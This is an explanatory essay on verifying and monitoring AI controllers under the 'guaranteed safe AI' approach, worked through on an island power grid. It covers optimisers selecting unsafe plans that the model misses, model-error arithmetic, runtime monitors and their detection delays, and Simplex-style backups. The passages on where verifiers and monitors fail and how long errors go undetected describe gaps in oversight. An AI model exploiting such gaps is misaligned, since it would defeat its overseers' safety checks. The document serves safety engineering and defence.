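Suppose 100 of 10,000 possible plans for running the grid are unsafe. The model passes all 9,900 safe plans and rejects 98 of the unsafe ones, but wrongly passes the other two. It classifies 99.98% of the plans correctly. A plan picked at random from those that pass would be unsafe about once in 5,000 times.

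A proposer that searches for the plan with the lowest fuel bill may pick exactly those two. Keeping the battery half full for emergencies uses more fuel because the generators have to run longer, so plans that drop this safety margin are among the cheapest. The verifier removes the plans whose danger appears in the model, and the two whose danger is missing from it are left at the top of the list.

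The same thing can happen with a safety specification. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* warns that a measure that tracks harm well in ordinary situations may stop doing so once a strong planner optimises for it, an effect known as Goodhart's law.

The statistical guarantee for conformance testing doesn't help here. It holds only if the test runs come from the same distribution as the later use, which Lützow and colleagues list as a limitation. A new controller changes that distribution even if nobody is looking for loopholes. If the old operators always kept the battery above 40%, their records contain no evidence about how it behaves when a new controller regularly takes it down to 12%.

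Random checks are also inefficient. If the islanders examined 300 randomly chosen passing plans in perfect detail, they would have only a 6% chance of finding at least one of the two bad ones. In this example, examining the ten cheapest would find both. Testers should therefore focus on the plans that the proposer's search is likely to select. They can let the proposer choose a plan, then test it with new measurements. They can also search for plans on which two separately built models disagree, or for conditions that push the real grid outside the model's predictions. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* accepts that such adversarial testing gives stronger evidence than ordinary testing.

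But if the chosen plan fails, the proposer will suggest another, and each new plan is another chance for a bad one to pass by luck. A tester can compensate by requiring more evidence. To limit the total chance of wrongly passing any of 10,000 bad plans to 5%, each plan would need about 1,215 Stressed hours without a blackout instead of 299. The number of hours per plan grows only with the logarithm of the number of plans. But testing all 10,000 plans this way would take about 12 million hours, so the islanders could run the test only on the few plans that reach the final stage.

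### Adding model error to the final figure

A proof might limit the chance of a disaster to one in a million, but this figure assumes that the model is right. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, show how to include the chance that it isn't. With X for the disaster and A for the argument being sound,

P(X) = P(X | A) P(A) + P(X | not A) P(not A).

If there is a 1% chance that the model is wrong, and a 1% chance of disaster if it is, the total is

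0.000001 × 0.99 + 0.01 × 0.01 ≈ 0.0001,

or about one in 10,000. That is a hundred times the proved risk, and almost all of it comes from the second term.

| Proved risk | Chance that the model is wrong | Risk if it is wrong | Total risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in a million | 1% | 1% | About 1 in 9,900 |
| 1 in a billion | 1% | 1% | About 1 in 10,000 |
| 1 in a million | 0.1% | 1% | About 1 in 91,000 |
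| 1 in a million | 1% | 50% | About 1 in 200 |

Improving the proof a thousandfold has almost no effect on the total risk, but making the model ten times less likely to be wrong cuts it by about nine tenths. The last row might describe a proposer that searches hard, since an error in the model is much more likely to cause harm if the proposer is looking for plans that exploit it.

An error in the model could also mean that the true risk is lower than calculated, but Ord and colleagues argue that when the calculated risk is extremely small, practically any other estimate would be higher. They think a second, independent argument would help, because it makes it less likely that every argument is flawed. For the islanders, this argument could rest on a separate team's model or on a physical safeguard such as the household fuses, which would lower the risk even when the model is wrong.

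The 1% figures are much harder to justify than the formula. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that between 0.1% and 1% of biomedical papers would be retracted if every journal received as much scrutiny as the best ones, and a sample of papers in Nature and the British Medical Journal in which about 11% of the statistical results contained errors, mostly from rounding or copying. These rates suggest that 1% is not too pessimistic, but they are a poor guide to models of power grids.

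They say an argument can fail through its background theory, its model or its calculations, and it helps to consider these separately. A small proof checker nearly eliminates errors in the calculations but has no effect on errors in the theory or the model. The best evidence about those would be a track record showing how many earlier models passed the same audits and tests, and how many of them later turned out to be wrong. By the same arithmetic as for blackouts, 299 models without a failure would support a failure rate of at most 1% with 95% confidence. Nobody has such a record for the world models these proposals need.

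*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* instead allows for model error one step at a time. If the chance of an error at each step is at most ε, whatever happened before, the chance of no error in n steps is at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. The errors don't have to be independent. But if ε limits only the average chance of an error at each step, taken over everything that might have happened earlier, the errors could be spread so that no two ever occur in the same run, and the guarantee falls to 1 − nε. With ten-minute steps and ε = 0.001, this lowers the guarantee for one day only from 87% to 86%, but it lowers the guarantee for a week from 36% to zero.

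The paper requires "reason to believe" in a value of ε but does not specify what would count as one. One candidate is a record of the grid staying inside the model, and about 3,000 independent steps of this kind would support ε = 0.001 with 95% confidence. Ten-minute steps would supply that many in three weeks, but steps from three weeks of calm weather are hardly independent and contain no evidence about storms. The record must also come from the kinds of state that the new controller will create. For engineered parts such as fuses or switches, failure records from thousands of identical units could be a better basis than a short record from one grid.

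The length of the guarantee matters just as much. For a 99% chance that the model holds for a whole year, ε must be about two in ten million, which would take about 300 years of clean data to support. For the same chance over a single day, 300 clean days are enough. If the days were independent and alike, the islanders could therefore collect the evidence for one-day approvals in under a year. They would have to accept that the model might be wrong on three or four days a year, and they would need a way to detect this before it caused a blackout.

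## Detecting a wrong model during operation

A model that has passed every audit and test can still become wrong when the grid changes. The last safeguard in these proposals is a runtime monitor, a program that checks incoming observations against the model while the system is in use. If an observation falls outside what the model allows, a backup controller takes over. The backup is simpler and has stronger guarantees, but it usually performs worse. On the island, it might run every diesel generator and keep the battery full, which wastes fuel.

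Dalrymple wants the monitor to focus on the assumptions that the safety proof used, because a mismatch there means the proof no longer applies. Mismatches elsewhere in the model may be harmless.

### A monitor derived from the proof

The simplest monitor would check the specification itself, but an alarm that sounds when the lights go out is too late. Mitsch and Platzer (2016), in *ModelPlex*, check every step against the model instead. Their running example is a water tank with level x and maximum level m. A controller sets the flow f at least once every ε seconds. In the model, the level after t seconds is

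x⁺ = x + f t,

and the controller may only choose flows with

−1 ≤ f ≤ (m − x)/ε,

so the tank cannot overflow before the controller acts again. Mitsch and Platzer proved that the tank never overflows in this model. If every step the real tank takes is one the model allows, the proof covers the real tank too.

Checking whether the model could have gone from the last reading to the current one is normally slow, because a model can contain loops, open choices and differential equations. A theorem prover therefore does the hard work in advance. It reduces the question to a few inequalities and proves that any step satisfying them is a step of the model. While the system runs, a small computer only has to put the readings into the inequalities. ModelPlex derives three monitors in this way:

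- The controller monitor checks each command before it reaches the valves and replaces it if the model forbids it.
- The model monitor compares each reading with the previous one to detect physical behaviour that the model does not allow.
- The prediction monitor checks whether the next state could be unsafe if the physics differed from the model by up to a stated amount.

In a simulation, the controller acted every two seconds. At 4 seconds it chose too large an inflow, and the controller monitor replaced the command. From 12 to 14 seconds, water also entered at a rate that was not in the model. The model monitor detected this at the next reading, and the disturbance was small enough for the backup to keep the tank from overflowing. A much larger disturbance could have filled the tank between readings.

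The prediction monitor is meant to close that gap, but someone has to set a limit on how far reality may differ from the model. Mitsch and Platzer say no method can guarantee safety without such a limit. They derived a prediction monitor only for the tank, and did 31 of the 135 proof steps by hand.

On the island, a step-by-step monitor would catch a voltage change outside the modelled range at the next reading, but would be much less useful for detecting errors in the model's probabilities.

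### How long a wrong probability goes unnoticed

In the islanders' model, a Normal grid becomes Stressed with a probability p of at most 0.10 per hour. Suppose the islanders accept a blackout probability of up to 0.01 over three hours. The controller passes because its worst-case probability is 0.0094. Then a new wind farm raises p to 0.20. No single hour can contradict the model, because the model allows the grid to become Stressed in any hour, so the monitor has to accumulate evidence over multiple hours.

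Cao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Anytime-Valid Runtime Monitoring of Learned Barrier Certificates*, do this with a series of bets against a safety certificate. On the island, the monitor could start with a total of 1 and update it after every hour that began in Normal. It multiplies the total by 0.20/0.10 = 2 if the grid has become Stressed and by 0.80/0.90 = 8/9 if it has not. If p really is 0.10, the average factor is

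0.1 × 2 + 0.9 × 8/9 = 1,

so the bets gain nothing on average. A theorem called Ville's inequality then limits the chance that the total ever reaches 100 to 1%, however long the test runs. The monitor sounds the alarm at 100.

With p at 0.20, the logarithm of the total grows by an average of 0.2 ln 2 + 0.8 ln(8/9) ≈ 0.0444 per hour. The alarm therefore takes about

ln 100 / 0.0444 ≈ 104 hours in Normal,

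or roughly six days by the clock. The proof does not apply during that time. The three-hour risk of a blackout may be as high as 0.018, nearly twice the accepted limit. The grid would become Stressed about 21 times before the alarm. If q, the hourly chance that a Stressed grid goes to Blackout, is at its upper limit of 0.04, about 7% of those episodes end in a blackout. The islanders could therefore expect one or two blackouts before the monitor told them anything was wrong.

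The delay depends on the size of the change and on how many false alarms people will tolerate. The figures below assume that the monitor bets on the correct new value of p. They are slightly too low because the total usually overshoots the threshold.

| New value of p | 10% false-alarm chance | 1% | 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.12 | 1,095 hours | 2,190 hours | 3,286 hours |
| 0.20 | 52 hours | 104 hours | 156 hours |
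| 0.40 | 7 hours | 15 hours | 22 hours |

A small change can go unnoticed for months. But the islanders will know when a wind farm is connected, so they should withdraw the controller's approval that day and verify the controller again. They need the statistical test for changes that nobody reports.

### Keeping a way back

An alarm is useful only if the backup controller can still keep the system safe. In the traditional Simplex architecture, engineers prove in advance that the backup controller is safe. *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi et al., 2021) describes a version that checks individual backup plans while the system runs, so neither the main controller nor the backup needs its own proof.

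1. A decision module starts with a stored sequence of commands that keeps the system safe for ever. For a car, the sequence might end with the car parked at the roadside.
2. The main controller suggests one command, and the backup controller adds a sequence that would bring the system to safety afterwards.
3. The module checks the whole sequence in the model. It accepts the sequence only if every state along the way is safe and the system would stay safe if the last command continued for ever.
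4. If the module accepts the sequence, it carries out the first command and stores the rest. Otherwise, or if the check takes too long, it carries out the next command from the sequence it already has.

The module always has a checked plan, so the system stays safe in the model even if both controllers make mistakes. Ammann points out that this also makes verification easier, because the main controller's actions only have to leave the system recoverable over the next step or two.

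If the island needs 300 kilowatts and a diesel generator takes ten minutes to start, the battery must keep at least 50 kilowatt-hours in reserve. The module would let an untrusted controller use the rest of the charge in any way, without requiring any proof about how that controller works.

Mehmood and colleagues tested this on simulated F-16 aircraft flying towards each other. With three aircraft, a collision-avoidance system based on neural networks let two of them come within 175 feet of each other. The same networks inside the new architecture kept all three at least 1,602 feet apart, more than the required 1,500. But the check assumes an accurate model of the aircraft. Likewise, if the island's diesel generator really takes twenty minutes to start, longer than in the model, the module will approve commands that leave too little charge.

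### A test on a real robot

In *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification*, Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues (2026) measured what happens when the backup's model is too simple. Their delivery robot had to stay within 1 metre of its path. A decision module predicted where the main controller would take the robot, and handed control to the backup if the backup might not be able to recover from there. The researchers deliberately introduced faults into the main controller.

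In simulations that used the same equations as the safety analysis, looking 0.05 seconds ahead kept the robot within the limit in all 4,000 runs. On the real robot, this short look-ahead failed badly. The table adds up the results for three circular tracks and three backup arrangements.

| Look-ahead | Times the backup took over | Safety violations | Largest distance from the path |
|---|---|---|---|
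| 0.05 seconds | 48 | 27 | 11.44 m |
| 0.25 seconds | 58 | 36 | 2.31 m |
| 0.50 seconds | 129 | 3 | 1.11 m |
| 0.75 seconds | 70 | 0 | 0.68 m |

The decision module took 0.028 milliseconds on average, so computing time was not an obstacle, but the safe look-ahead came from experiments rather than from the proof. If the takeovers were independent, observing 70 without a violation rules out failure rates above about 4% with 95% confidence. This is good evidence that monitoring helps on pavements like those tested, but it falls far short of establishing the tiny failure probabilities targeted in these proposals.

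Timing also matters in other recent experiments. After the hardest pushes, the monitor in *Active Reachability Learning for Humanoid Recoverability Monitoring* (2026) gave a warning an average of 0.58 seconds before a walking robot hit the ground. In *Dual Stress* (2026), braking at the alarm prevented 82 of 85 simulated collisions, though the researchers had not yet checked how many braking at other moments would have prevented. *RESCUE* (2026) argues for judging a monitor together with the intervention it triggers, because an alarm helps only while an effective intervention is still available.

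### What a monitor cannot catch

Some harm can occur before a monitor has enough evidence to show that the model is wrong. A monitor that counts blackouts cannot confirm that they have become more frequent until several have happened, and if the first accident is a catastrophe, the evidence comes too late. Monitoring warning signs such as stress or low voltage is better, but some accidents happen without them.

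A monitor also cannot compare the model with quantities that nobody measures. If the island's battery has no thermometer, a controller can overheat it while every voltage reading looks normal. *Verified Runtime Validation for Partially Observable Hybrid Systems* (2018) extends ModelPlex to systems whose sensors measure only part of the state. Even so, the readings may fit some possible value of an unmeasured quantity without showing its true value.

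Even an immediate handover comes too late for some actions. Stopping a DNA synthesiser does not bring back a sequence that has already been shipped. Irreversible actions therefore need stronger evidence before they start, and perhaps a person's approval.

Finally, the backup may share the main controller's mistake. If both rely on the manual's figure for the battery's capacity and that figure is wrong, switching between them does not help. *Synergistic Simplex* (2026) notes that extra copies of a system remain vulnerable to shared design faults, and recommends backups that use different algorithms or sensors. On the island, the household fuses would still help, though they can't replace a failed generator.

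### If the guarantee were real, why monitor?

The guarantee is conditional on the world model being right, so Ammann describes runtime monitoring as an additional layer of defence against errors in the model. That condition is also the reply to Hatfield-Dodds, who called monitoring an excellent idea but said it would be pointless for anyone who believed they had a guarantee.

The reply is correct, and engineers would be reckless to leave the monitor out. But Hatfield-Dodds has a point about the name, and another participant in the same discussion thought "guaranteed safe" was a misnomer for an approach that relies on several imperfect layers. The islanders' safety depends on how quickly the monitor detects an error and whether the backup still works, and the proof about the main controller covers neither. Anyone who tells the islanders that the controller is guaranteed safe should also mention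 the 104 hours.

### Approvals that expire

The islanders can limit the damage from an undetected error by approving the controller for only a short period at a time. At the end of each period, the cautious backup takes over automatically unless the verifier has approved the controller again, so the backup also takes over if a proof is delayed or fails.

Shorter periods make each proof easier but leave less time to find the next proof. If verifying a day's operation takes four hours, the islanders must start at eight in the evening to renew at midnight, and the proof must cover every state the grid might reach by midnight. Renewal is also a good time to check what the sensors miss, such as the battery's temperature.

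Frequent renewal doesn't speed up the statistical test and can disable it. If the monitor reset its total to 1 every three hours, a period that began in Normal could include at most two moves to Stressed, and the total could never exceed 4. But a test that never restarts can be slow. After 720 Normal hours with p at 0.10, the total will typically have shrunk so much that detecting the wind farm takes about 700 more hours. A reasonable compromise is to start a new test every week and keep the old ones running. With a 1% false-alarm chance for each test, the islanders should expect at most about one false alarm every two years.

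### From an alarm to a corrected model

After an alarm, the backup should stay in control while engineers look for the cause, which could be a faulty sensor, bad luck, a change to the grid or an old error in the model. Mitsch and Platzer treat frequent violations as a sign that people should revise the model.

The data that triggered the alarm are a poor basis for setting new numbers, because the test stops when the evidence looks worst. For example, the alarm could sound after 29 Normal hours, ten of which ended in stress. Those hours give an estimate of 0.34 for p, even if the true value is 0.20. The engineers should use these data to look for a cause, then collect fresh data to set the range. Cao and colleagues suggest using the recorded behaviour to repair the certificate, but they warn that repeated repairs cannot guarantee that the new certificate is valid everywhere.

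Widening a range after every alarm without finding the cause would eventually produce a vacuous bound. If the engineers trace the extra stress to the wind farm, they can add wind speed to the model and allow a higher p only when the wind is variable. Other people should audit the change, especially if an AI system drafted it. The engineers can use the version-control store to identify which proofs to rerun.

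The old controller may fail verification under the corrected model. If the engineers only raise the limit on p to 0.20, the worst-case risk becomes 0.018 and the verifier rejects the controller. If a larger battery reserve cut the upper limit on q from 0.04 to 0.02, the risk would fall to about 0.009, and the islanders could approve a controller that maintains this reserve.
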